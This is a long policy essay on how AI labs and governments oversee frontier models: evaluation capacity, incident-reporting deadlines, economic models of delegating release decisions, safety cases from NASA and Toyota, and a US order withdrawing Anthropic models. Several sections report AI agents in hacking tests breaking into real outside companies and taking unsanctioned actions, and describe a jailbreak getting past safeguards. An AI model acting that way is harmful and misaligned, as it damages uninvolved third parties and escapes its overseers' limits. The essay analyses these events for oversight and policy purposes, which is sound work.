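Pan reports in *Criminal Hackers Used AI to Find, Weaponize Software Flaw, Google Says* that CAISI signed agreements in 2026 to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release, adding to its August 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. If all of the 40 or so evaluations CAISI had completed by May 2026 came after those first agreements, it managed about two a month. Anthropic's account of the test incidents alone names at least six versions of Claude from the first nine months of 2026. If the other four companies produced models at that rate, CAISI would have about 40 models a year to test, well above its past pace.

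The comparison is rough, because one evaluation may examine a single hazard for a few days and another may take weeks. A count of evaluations also leaves out how many people worked on each and whether they finished before the release. The EU's AI Office has a similar problem of scale. The European Commission planned for more than 140 staff when it set up the office in 2024, but these include lawyers, economists and administrators, and they do much besides testing models.

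In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for the government, contained an incident in one of its own tests much faster than it detected the incident or told OpenAI, one of whose models was involved. The hacking test began on 25 July, with internet access deliberately switched on to make conditions realistic. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July, and that agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. According to OpenAI (2026), AISI contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it but did not tell the company until 3 August.

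Incident-reporting laws limit only part of this delay. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will give developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California usually allows 15 days. A panel convened by California's governor has proposed cutting that to 48 hours, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. In California the clock starts when the developer discovers the incident, so any months it goes unnoticed do not count. Once the report arrives, it joins whatever queue the receiving office already has.

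A shorter deadline also means a less considered report. Anthropic spent six days on its July account and still misjudged the cause, and a two-day deadline is unlikely to have improved it. The EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, asks for an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month. An agency can therefore act on the first message without treating it as a settled explanation of the cause, but it must find time to read three reports on each incident.

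### Would the labs have warned one another?

The break-ins during Irregular's tests give a rare chance to compare when things went wrong with when anyone knew.

| Developer of the model | Break-in | Developer learned of it | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (fourth case found) | January 2026 | August | 9 September |
| Anthropic (first three cases) | April at the earliest | 24 July | 30 July |
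| Google | May | Late July | 18 September |
| Meta | Date not published | Late July | 5 August |
| OpenAI | Date not published | 29 July | 4 August |

Most of the known delay came before anyone noticed the break-ins. Anthropic's January break-in went undetected for about seven months, and the earliest of the other break-ins for about three. Two of the three organisations affected by the others had not noticed them either, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it published. Nobody could have sent a warning through a shared channel in May, because nobody had detected the break-ins by then.

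One public disclosure exposed a fault affecting four companies in little more than a week, without any formal channel. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, which had happened during a different test. On 23 July Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests and began searching its own records, and the next day it identified its first three incidents. It told Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July. Griffin and Metz's *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing* reports that Meta also learned of its case from Irregular. Financial Express' *How Google Gemini hacked 3 companies during AI safety tests* says that OpenAI took about a week to detect the Hugging Face attack and was slow to disclose it, so compulsory reporting might have exposed the fault somewhat sooner.

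A reporting channel would almost certainly not have prevented Google's incidents, which were over by the end of May. It might have done so if someone had noticed Anthropic's January case at the time, but that would have required better monitoring, which a reporting channel can't replace. Whether a channel would have helped Meta or OpenAI is unclear, because neither company has said when its models broke in. It could have helped them only if a break-in took place in the short period between the first useful report and Irregular's call.

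It is harder to say whether a faster warning would have prevented AISI's accident. Anthropic identified its incidents on Friday 24 July, and AISI began its test the next day, using models that included Mythos 5, which had been involved in one of those incidents. A same-day notice might have persuaded AISI to cut off internet access or watch the run more closely. However, OpenAI had announced the Hugging Face break-in four days earlier, and AISI still left internet access on. AISI already knew that its agents were online, whereas Anthropic and Irregular had not realised that theirs were, so the useful part of a warning would have been how Mythos 5 behaved.

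The wording of a warning would have mattered too. Irregular traces the problem to a single test scenario, in which the fictional company happened to share its name with a real domain, but Anthropic's first three incidents each involved a different scenario. A notice telling other labs to check that company name would have missed two of the three incidents, while a notice that Irregular's machines might be online would have covered all three. Anyone writing the notice on the first day would have had to guess which description of the problem was right.

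Labs would also have to agree on what to report. Google confirmed the incident on the day the Wall Street Journal broke the story, about seven weeks after Irregular had notified the labs (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). Google said it had kept quiet because its safety measures had worked, with its model stopping once it identified the companies as real. By then Irregular had fixed the fault, so Google's silence probably did not expose Irregular's other customers to it. California's law would probably not have required a report either, because nobody was hurt and there is no sign that the model deceived its developer.

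But Google's result would have been useful to Anthropic, whose models had encountered the same fault and in some runs kept attacking. It was also useful to anyone trying to judge how far they can rely on a model's training when a test's containment fails. A channel limited to what each lab defines as a failure would have left the result out.

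## When should the people closest to a risk make the decision?

Even a safety board with no backlog depends on what the teams choose to tell it. Suppose the engineer's colleagues have spent a year on their model and will gain promotions and standing in the lab if it comes out on time. Nobody lies about the pathogen result, but the team's memo calls it "a few anomalous runs". The board knows that the team wants the release, so it cannot tell whether the mild wording reflects a mild danger. If the lab let the team decide, no information would get lost in a memo, but the team's wish for a release would affect the decision directly.

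Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, compared the drawbacks of delegating a decision with those of keeping control. If a manager delegates, the subordinate's bias affects the decision, and if the manager keeps control, a biased subordinate holds back information. Dessein concluded that a manager should delegate to a better-informed subordinate unless the difference between their interests is large relative to the manager's uncertainty.

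### What a biased report is worth

The underlying model of reporting comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). A well-informed sender advises a receiver, who then makes a decision that affects them both. If their interests differ, the sender reveals only a range within which the truth lies.

*Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) uses a version with simple numbers. Let θ be how widely the lab should release a model, from 0 (keeping it in-house) to 1 (offering it to everyone). All values are equally likely beforehand, and only the team learns the true one. If the lab chooses *a*, it loses (*a* − θ)². The team always prefers a release wider than θ by a fixed amount *b*, its bias.

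A team with a bias of 0.1 and the power to decide always chooses θ + 0.1, so the lab loses 0.1², or 0.010. If the board decides instead and believes whatever figure the team reports, the team will report θ + 0.1. The board will learn to subtract the 0.1, the team will add more, and soon the board will learn nothing from exact figures.

The team can still report honestly if its report is less precise. It reveals only whether θ is above or below 0.3, and the board picks the middle of that range, 0.15 or 0.65. A team whose true figure is exactly 0.3 wants a release of 0.4, which is halfway between the two, so it has no preference between them. Teams with lower figures prefer 0.15 and teams with higher ones prefer 0.65, so none of them gains by lying. But the board can now be wrong by as much as 0.35, and its average loss is 0.031. With no report, it would choose 0.5 and lose 0.083 on average.

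| Team's bias | Loss if the team decides | Loss if the board decides after a report | Loss if the board decides with no report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.031 | 0.083 |
| 0.2 | 0.040 | 0.061 | 0.083 |
| 0.3 | 0.090 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

In the first two rows, the loss is 1/48, or about 0.021, higher when the board decides than when the team does. Keeping control removes the team's bias from the decision, but that bias makes the team's report so vague that the lab ends up worse off. Once the bias reaches 0.25, reports carry no information. Delegation is still better until the bias reaches about 0.29, and at 0.3 the board does slightly better by ignoring the team and choosing 0.5 every time.

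The board's trouble arises partly because it cannot commit in advance to how it will use each report. Mookherjee (2009), in *Incentives in Hierarchies*, explains that a central body that could do so would be able to match the results of any delegated arrangement, provided communication took no time or effort and its subordinates did not collude. A lab partly makes this commitment when it publishes test thresholds with fixed consequences. The team would then have less reason to slant its wording, though it might still choose easier tests.

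A board could compromise by letting the team propose a release and keeping the power to veto it. Dessein found that keeping a veto usually leaves a manager worse off than delegating fully, except when the conflict of interest is extreme. One reason is that a team expecting a veto may propose whatever will get past the board, so its proposal reveals less about what it knows. Marino (2007), in *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication*, showed that this result does not hold in another plausible model, so the theory does not establish a general rule about vetoes.

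### When several teams' choices must fit together

One team's choice can also affect another's. Suppose two product teams each decide how strictly their model refuses questions about biology. They serve different customers, but if one model is much more permissive, people will take their refused questions to it. Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek (2008), in *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?*, studied a company with two divisions in this position. The first division's profit is

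π₁ = *K*₁ − (*d*₁ − θ₁)² − δ(*d*₁ − *d*₂)²

where *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the two divisions' decisions, θ₁ is the decision that would best suit the first division's own conditions, and *K*₁ is the most it could earn. The first squared term is the cost of adapting badly to local conditions. The second is the cost of failing to coordinate, and δ measures how much that matters compared with adaptation. The second division's profit has the same form. Each manager gives a weight λ, between one half and one, to their own division's profit and the rest to the other's. An independent headquarters wants the largest total.

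Even when coordination matters a great deal, it is often better to let two managers decide for themselves than to have headquarters decide. Managers who expect headquarters to impose a compromise exaggerate how unusual their own conditions are, to pull the compromise their way. The more coordination matters, the closer headquarters pushes both decisions to the middle, and the more the managers exaggerate. When the managers decide for themselves, both lose if their choices clash, so as coordination becomes more important they pay more attention to each other and have less need to exaggerate.

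According to the paper's formulas, when δ is 1, managers who give their own division a weight of 0.75 would each like headquarters to believe that local conditions are 29% more extreme than they are. When δ is 10, this rises to 47%. The exaggeration they would like a fellow manager to believe falls from 74% to 53%. Headquarters always hears the more accurate account, but its advantage shrinks as coordination matters more.

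Managers who give their own division a weight below 17/28, or about 61%, do better without headquarters, however much coordination matters. Headquarters does better when managers are strongly biased and coordination is important. For managers who care only about their own division, with δ at 1, the average loss relative to the underlying uncertainty is 0.46 under headquarters and 0.50 without it. Even a perfectly informed headquarters would lose 0.40, because some compromise is unavoidable. Headquarters also does relatively better if one division moves first, since that division chooses what suits it and leaves the other to adjust.

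Alonso and colleagues did not test these predictions statistically, but they cite two companies whose history fits them. Before 1918 General Motors paid each division manager a share of that division's profit alone, and managers sometimes acted against the company's interests. It later set up committees where divisions exchanged information, and began paying bonuses that also depended on the whole company's profit. BP's exploration business went through something similar in the 1990s after splitting into nearly 50 units. In both cases the company reduced the managers' bias and left most decisions with them.

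### A team that wants its release

Both models suggest that the engineer's lab should reward her team for the whole lab's safety record and then let them make more decisions. That is sensible for choices such as which experiments to run, but the assumptions behind the case for delegation are much less likely to hold for the release of a dangerous model.

The most important assumption is that losses are moderate and the same in both directions. In the first model, a release that is slightly too wide causes no more loss than one that is slightly too narrow. If overshooting instead causes 100 times the loss of undershooting by the same amount, and the team still overshoots by 0.1, delegation produces an average loss of 1.0. A board that knows nothing can limit the release to about 0.09 and reduce the average loss to 0.28. The ignorant board does better than the team once overshooting causes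 more than about 23 times the loss of undershooting. Such a board would hold back many harmless models, but it could still release them later.

Like Fama and Jensen's argument, the models leave out people outside the organisation. Headquarters in the second model aims only to maximise the two divisions' total profit, so moving the decision up to headquarters does little to protect outsiders from a pathogen.

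Release decisions are often yes or no, which changes the result even when losses are moderate. Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2014) found in *Accept or Reject* that when the person deciding has no information of their own, useful advice leads to the same outcome as delegation. A team recommends release whenever it would have released the model itself, and a board that can only follow or ignore the recommendation will follow it if recommended releases are good on average. The board's approval then doesn't change the outcome. The US aviation regulator's reliance on Boeing employees to certify parts of their own aircraft carries the same risk.

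However, the board should not follow the recommendation if rare disasters make the average release harmful. This would happen if 99 in 100 recommended releases each brought a benefit of 1 and the other did damage of 200. A board that cannot identify the bad release should then refuse them all until it has its own evidence. It therefore needs its own testers more than longer memos from the team.

Dessein's model also assumes that the team already knows the truth. But the engineer does not know whether her result is a fault, and her team must decide whether to spend two weeks finding out. *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication* (2019) considers a case where the expert chooses what to learn. An expert who will make the decision learns what serves their own interests, while one who can only advise may have to learn things useful to both sides, because the decision-maker will discount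 anything else. If the team can release the model on its own authority, it has little reason to investigate a result that could only delay the release.

A board can't easily tell how biased its advisers are. An engineer may be cautious by temperament, and her manager may be desperate to launch. *Communication Breakdown* (Rush, Smirnov and Wait, 2010) found that when an expert's bias is uncertain, a decision-maker can do better by keeping control and asking for advice than by delegating.

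*Leveraging private information when interests diverge* (Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment on how people behave when their interests conflict only in some situations. A "worker" knew which of four situations had arisen, and a "manager" did not. In three of the situations, both earned the most from the same project. In the fourth, the manager's best project earned the manager 120 and the worker 10, and the worker's best project reversed those amounts. Managers could choose a project after hearing from the worker, or delegate the choice while excluding some projects.

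Workers almost always told the truth when their interests agreed with their managers' and distorted it when they conflicted. Their messages were more informative than the simplest equilibrium predictions, and managers often kept control. These results make advice look more reliable for most businesses than for a safety board. A team that has earned the board's trust by reporting honestly on 19 harmless models may still distort its report on a dangerous one.

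The experiment also shows how limited delegation can help. To maximise expected earnings, a manager should have left every project open to the worker if their interests agreed more than 70% of the time. If they agreed between about 52% and 70% of the time, the manager should have excluded the project the worker would prefer when their interests conflicted and left the other two open. Managers did set tighter limits when conflict was more likely. A lab could similarly let a team choose among several kinds of restricted access but not let it publish the weights.

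Keeping control of one activity can also affect what a lab hears about others. Alonso (2009), in *Strategic control and strategic communication*, found that a manager who gives up control of one activity may get better information about another when the two are complements, but that sharing control makes communication worse when they are substitutes.

### Perrow's dilemma

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that no way of assigning control is satisfactory for hazardous technologies that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts interact in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot directly see. In a tightly coupled system, one step quickly triggers the next, leaving little time to pause.

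Local control suits complex systems, because people near a fault can probe it and work out what is happening, but central control suits tightly coupled systems, because the response must be immediate and everyone must follow the same plan. A nuclear power station is both complex and tightly coupled, so its operators would have to improvise while also following a central plan.

Perrow's main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, while a light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators thought the system held too much water and cut back the emergency supply. More than two hours passed before someone shut a backup valve, and much of the reactor core melted. The operators were closest to the danger, but their instruments and training misled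 them.

Perrow thought society should abandon nuclear power because it needs both central and local control, and no way of organising it could provide both. By contrast, he considered dams tightly coupled but simple, which suits central control, and research firms complex but loosely coupled, which suits local control. Much of a frontier lab's work resembles that of a research firm, since a puzzling result can usually wait a few days. AI agents with internet access are more tightly coupled, because they may do harm before anyone understands the first warning. A lab can loosen the coupling by cutting off that access or releasing a model to a few users first, which gives people near the problem time to think.

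In 2001 another sociologist, Andrew Hopkins, disputed Perrow's interpretation of Three Mile Island. Eighteen months before the accident, a similar valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there had also cut back the emergency water. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors had urged it to send plants clearer instructions, but it had not done so. On this view, an ordinary management failure caused the accident, and a central office could have prevented it by acting on the engineer's memo. Hopkins also argued that Perrow's categories were too vague to test the theory properly.

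### Authority that moves

In the 1980s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began to study organisations that did dangerous work with surprisingly few accidents. Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts (1987) described flight operations on US Navy aircraft carriers, where rank normally matters a great deal. Even the most junior sailor on the flight deck had the authority and the duty to suspend operations without asking a superior if they saw a danger. Officers might criticise the decision afterwards, but they did not punish an honest mistake.

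La Porte and Paula Consolini (1991) found that authority on aircraft carriers and in air traffic control centres shifted with the pace of work. In quiet periods, people followed rank and written procedure. When traffic was heavy, they deferred to whoever had the most skill at the task, and controllers gathered round a busy colleague's screen to help spot trouble. In certain emergencies, they switched to roles they had been assigned and had rehearsed.

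This answers part of Perrow's argument, because one organisation can switch from centralised to distributed authority within a day. But the switch to rehearsed roles works only for emergencies that someone has foreseen. A lab could rehearse what to do when an agent escapes its test environment, but rehearsing for a kind of behaviour that no model has yet shown would be much harder.

The economic models help explain why local authority suits a flight deck. Sailors who ignore a danger may be killed by it, so their interests are close to the Navy's. A mistaken halt also does little harm, since a pilot who cannot land can usually go round again. The engineer's colleagues would bear little of the harm from a bad release but much of the harm from a delay, so the carrier studies more strongly support giving them the power to stop a release than the power to approve one.

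The political scientist Scott Sagan was much more sceptical of such organisations. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993) he examined US nuclear forces, which had discipline, money and backup systems, and found a string of near-accidents. On 28 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile heading from Cuba towards Florida. A test tape was simulating an attack when a satellite came over the horizon, and the operators mistook the combination for a real launch. The operators were closest to the evidence, so a rule giving such people authority would have been disastrous if it had covered retaliation.

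Nancy Leveson and colleagues (2009) criticised both schools for confusing reliability with safety. Reliable teams can still create systemic risk, and people who see only one part of a system cannot judge the whole. They also noted that air traffic control deliberately keeps aircraft far apart, which leaves time to correct an error. The controllers' good record may therefore owe as much to this loose coupling as to how they share authority. Leveson and colleagues accepted that local staff must sometimes act at once, but wanted an analysis of the whole system to shape what those staff were free to do.

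### A cord that calls for help

Toyota's assembly plants show how an organisation can let anyone stop work without stopping it constantly. A worker who sees a defect pulls a cord or, in some plants, presses a button, which lights a signal and summons the team leader. The line stops only if the leader has not cleared the problem by the time the car reaches the end of that work area.

Kazuhiro Mishina's 1992 Harvard Business School case study of Toyota's Kentucky plant reported that an assembly-line worker pulled the cord to signal a problem nearly a dozen times a shift on average, and that typically one of those pulls stopped the line. Most pulls were therefore requests for help, which the team leader settled within about a minute using knowledge that head office didn't have. The line stopped if the leader couldn't settle the problem in time. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for serious alarms has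 the same default but allows more time.

The comparison is less helpful for the engineer's result. A Toyota worker can check a loose bolt against a known standard, and the team leader can tighten it. The engineer has no agreed standard for how many dangerous answers in several hundred runs are too many, and her manager may need weeks to find the cause. If her lab copied the cord exactly, the release would stop after a minute and stay stopped, so colleagues might press her not to pull it. Toyota workers also pull the cord every hour, so they don't need the courage it would take to be the first person in two years to hold up a launch.

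### The case for an independent technical authority

In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam hit the left wing of the space shuttle Columbia during launch. NASA engineers assessing the damage wanted the military to photograph the wing in orbit, and staff made three separate requests for images. Mission managers did not pursue them. On 1 February the shuttle broke up as it re-entered the atmosphere, killing all seven astronauts.

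The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported that August that managers had wanted the engineers to show that the pictures were necessary, but the engineers could not show how bad the damage was without them. NASA normally required proof that a flight was safe, but here the engineers had to prove that it was unsafe. The managers who judged their evidence were also responsible for the schedule, and NASA was pressing to launch a part of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004. The programme itself provided much of the funding for its safety staff.

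The board recommended an independent technical authority that would set the shuttle's technical requirements and be the only body able to waive them. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and verify for itself that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. In the terms of the economic models, NASA had already centralised the decision but given it to people with a strong bias, so the board wanted to keep it central and change who held it.

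The case also involved two separate decisions that a lab might give to the same person. NASA could safely have let the engineers decide whether to take photographs, because photographs would have taken few resources and committed the agency to nothing. Flying with a known defect could kill the crew, and the board wanted someone with no stake in the schedule to decide whether that risk was acceptable. By the same reasoning, the engineer should be able to order two more weeks of tests herself, but neither she nor her product manager should be able to accept the risk of a release.

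NASA adopted a version of the proposal, and its limits soon became clear. In June 2006 the chief engineer and the head of safety both declined to approve the launch of the shuttle Discovery because they worried that more foam might break off. Michael Griffin, NASA's administrator, overruled them. They accepted his decision because the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery flew in July and returned safely.

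One safe flight does not show that Griffin judged the risk correctly, and the two officials could not stop him. But unlike the engineers in 2003, they did not have to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, and their objection reached the person in charge before the launch. They also had a reason to give way, because the astronauts would still have somewhere to go if the officials turned out to be right. That reason would not apply to a lab publishing a model's weights.

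## What happened when the US government ordered a deployed model withdrawn?

In June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department issued an order that led the company to switch both models off worldwide. Unlike NASA's administrator, who was ruling on his own agency's launch, the department was stopping a private company's product after launch. Most of the details come from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in presenting the order as a mistake. Officials have explained it mainly in short public remarks and anonymous briefings.

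### A voluntary scheme and a compulsory order

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary testing scheme. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models were "covered frontier models". Developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. This part of the order did not authorise a compulsory licence for releasing a model. But the order left the departments' existing legal powers in place, and ten days later the Commerce Department used one of them to demand a licence.

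Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June, before the scheme existed. The two share the same underlying model. Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was open only to a small group of trusted organisations that defend computer systems.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to get round its safeguards. Everyone involved knew that Fable could be jailbroken to some extent. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute built a jailbreak within hours when it tested the model, and that Anthropic disclosed this itself. Anthropic claimed only that nobody had found a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. The dispute that followed was therefore about how much one particular jailbreak mattered.

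### How the warning reached the government

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's main investors, bypassed some of Fable's safeguards within two days of its release. *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on Thursday 11 June, during a scheduled call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did that day, adding that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every lab's models. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model* cites a different account, by Politico, in which the government had asked Amazon for feedback on Fable.

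The two sides also disagree about what happened next. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act* describes about 24 hours of talks and quotes a senior White House official who called the order "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". A source close to Anthropic told Nolan that the company had no earlier sign that officials saw a national security threat, and then had 90 minutes to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. Nolan dates the first contact with Anthropic to Friday, so the government probably spent some of the 24 hours in internal discussions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the jailbreak was narrow, and the company did not take the models down.

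At 5:21pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He barred the company from giving any foreign national access to either model without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. He gave no basis for the restrictions, according to News Times (2026), which carried Bloomberg's report on the letter. Anthropic had to work out from conversations that the concern was a jailbreak. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued the same day, said the company had received only "verbal evidence" and had reviewed a report that it believed prompted the order.

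### An order about foreigners that shut out everyone

The order took effect at once and covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, so blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, and an American company might also have built Fable into software that its foreign staff used. Anthropic therefore cut off every customer. The ban also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Jimmy Goodrich, an export-control expert at the University of California, told Reuters that it stopped Canadian and British staff from doing research and development (*Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown*).

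Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice telling one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that he cited a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, but applied the restriction to every foreign nationality. US rules can treat handing technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. But Fable users receive only the model's answers, not its weights, so the essay questions whether those rules apply. The department could reply that a rival can copy much of a model's ability by training another model on its answers, a danger Anthropic has often warned about. Legion Legaltech, a private company, challenged the order in court on 23 June.

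Withdrawing Mythos 5 is harder to explain than withdrawing Fable. A jailbreak of Fable was worrying because it might give the public abilities that Mythos users already had. That risk gave officials little reason to take Mythos away from American organisations using it for defence.

### How good was the evidence?

Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify several software weaknesses and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that, in its later tests, less capable models found the same weaknesses and all eight of the other models it tried could produce the same demonstration. If so, the examples in Amazon's report gave attackers nothing new. Anthropic also maintains that the jailbreak exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos apart, but this is harder to establish because it concerns everything the jailbreak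 might have unlocked, not just a few known examples.

CAISI tested Fable's original safeguards and a later version and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", though strong safeguards can still have a serious gap.

The government had reasonable grounds for alarm. Anthropic had described models of this class as too dangerous for general release without safeguards, so any report of a flaw in those safeguards deserved attention. Amazon had invested in Anthropic and had little reason to exaggerate. According to Financial Express, Semafor reported that officials also suspected a group linked to China of using the jailbreak, though their evidence was unclear. Anthropic disputed this and said nobody had raised it with the company.

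Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary responsible for export controls, defended the order before a House committee in July. He said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk, and named CAISI as the body that makes such assessments, according to S&P Global (2026). This is hard to reconcile with Transformer's account, in which CAISI had only a marginal role. Kessler may have been referring to tests the government took part in before the release.

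On the evening of the order, Anthropic was already saying that other public models could find the same weaknesses. Government testers could have tried to reproduce that result over the weekend, a fairly simple check that would have given Lutnick better evidence for deciding whether to keep or narrow the order. The evidence officials had on Friday may have justified a short pause, but it only weakly supported a withdrawal with no end date.

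### A fast stop and a slow correction

| Interval | Time taken |
|---|---|
| Release to order | 3 days |
| Jassy's call to order | About 1 day |
| Order to partial clearance of Mythos 5 | 14 days |
| Order to lifting of controls | 18 days |
| Order to Fable 5's return | 19 days |

A central authority can act quickly. Lutnick needed no vote or court order, and Kessler told the committee that this kind of letter, unlike a licence application, did not require review by other departments. Anthropic had not published the weights, so it could cut off access everywhere, including on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud services that offered Fable. But reviewers might have caught the problem of checking nationality, or asked why the order included Mythos.

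On 26 June, Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations and Anthropic's foreign staff to use Mythos 5 again. He kept the controls on Fable and reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* quotes him as saying that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" the model.

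By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a small AI system that detects and blocks risky requests. The company says the classifier stops the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless coding work. If the jailbreak was dangerous, the 18-day withdrawal allowed time for a useful repair. Anthropic says it was not dangerous, and if that is right, customers lost access for that time and got back a slightly worse model.

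In offshore drilling, too, stopping work is easier than restarting it, but the person who decides on a restart has a defined test, which is whether the danger has passed. Lutnick had not said what the danger was, so Anthropic could not know what would count as removing it. The company did not object to the government having stop authority, and said officials should be able to block unsafe releases under a clear and transparent law. California's governor has since promoted a shutdown power of his own.

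### OpenAI's restricted launch

Officials intervened earlier in the release of OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6. The company had been previewing it to the government for about a month when two White House offices asked for a limited release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first such request before a launch. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 partners, and the government had to approve each customer. The limits were more severe than OpenAI had expected, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

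Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI described its restriction as voluntary, unlike Anthropic's. But two weeks after the order against Anthropic, OpenAI had good reason to agree to the restriction. Kessler made the pressure explicit in July, when he said companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the executive order's path.

Acting before launch had a practical advantage because no customer yet relied on GPT-5.6. Still, OpenAI argued that this kind of government access process should not become the "long-term default", partly because it kept the best tools from people who would use them.

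### Can an approver say yes without a standard?

Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, argued in late June that the administration had created a licensing system without knowing what a company must do to get a licence. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, he predicted that officials would refuse to let labs release models as capable as Mythos until they had a safety standard they trusted. Officials also have an incentive to refuse, because they may be blamed for an attack if they approve a model and see little of what the public loses if they don't.

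Ball thought the security concerns were serious, but that repeated refusals could make them harder to address. Developers learn how to improve safeguards partly by watching large numbers of people use a model, and they recover much of the cost of training in the few months before competitors catch up. He also doubted that the government had the expertise to write a good standard soon. CAISI's staff had reportedly spent much of the crisis under a stop-work order that barred them from even communicating with other agencies. Ball said he was not giving OpenAI's view, which suggests he has a tie to the company, and OpenAI has a stake in the argument.

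His prediction was too strong. Lutnick cleared Fable within days, and OpenAI released its Astra model in September after a government review, although officials had published no standard in either case. His underlying complaint is more convincing, because each company had to negotiate its own approval and its rivals could learn little from the result. With a published standard, a lab could test its model before seeking approval, and outsiders could judge whether officials had treated two companies alike.

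### Grading a jailbreak

After Fable returned, Anthropic published a draft severity scale that it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), each meant to be several times more serious than the last. Reviewers score a jailbreak on four measures:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different harmful tasks it works for
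- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily someone could find or obtain it

They add the scores to get a provisional level, which they may raise but not lower. If the jailbreak gives an attacker nothing beyond existing tools, they rate it CJS-0, whatever its other scores.

By that rule, Amazon's finding would probably rate CJS-0, if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right. The scale is Anthropic's own, and the company benefits from a low rating. But CNAS, a Washington think tank, independently proposed a scale that also gives a low rating to abilities that are already available. Under its proposal, CAISI and the NSA would reproduce each jailbreak, test it on other companies' models and assess its severity, so the company whose model is at fault would not make the assessment. Officials could then choose a proportionate response, from asking for a repair to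 cutting off public access.

Because the scale compares a jailbreak with existing tools, the same jailbreak gets a lower score as widely available models get better at hacking, even though attackers as a whole have become more dangerous. The scale can help officials decide whether withdrawing one model would achieve much, but they would need another measure of the total risk.

### The testing programme since June

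Officials finished the voluntary framework in early August and showed it to selected companies, but did not publish it. According to Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either. Open models are exempt. Various officials share the review, and no single office is in charge. During the 30 days, the developer must limit its own employees' access to the model and keep detailed logs of who uses it.

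Companies at the August meeting could not photograph the final document, so they have been relying on memory. Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reported that by September they still did not know how to start a review or exactly which models it covered. One source said the government's definition amounted to telling developers that they would know a frontier model when they were making one. The process has worked at least once, however. Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the review of Astra "productive".

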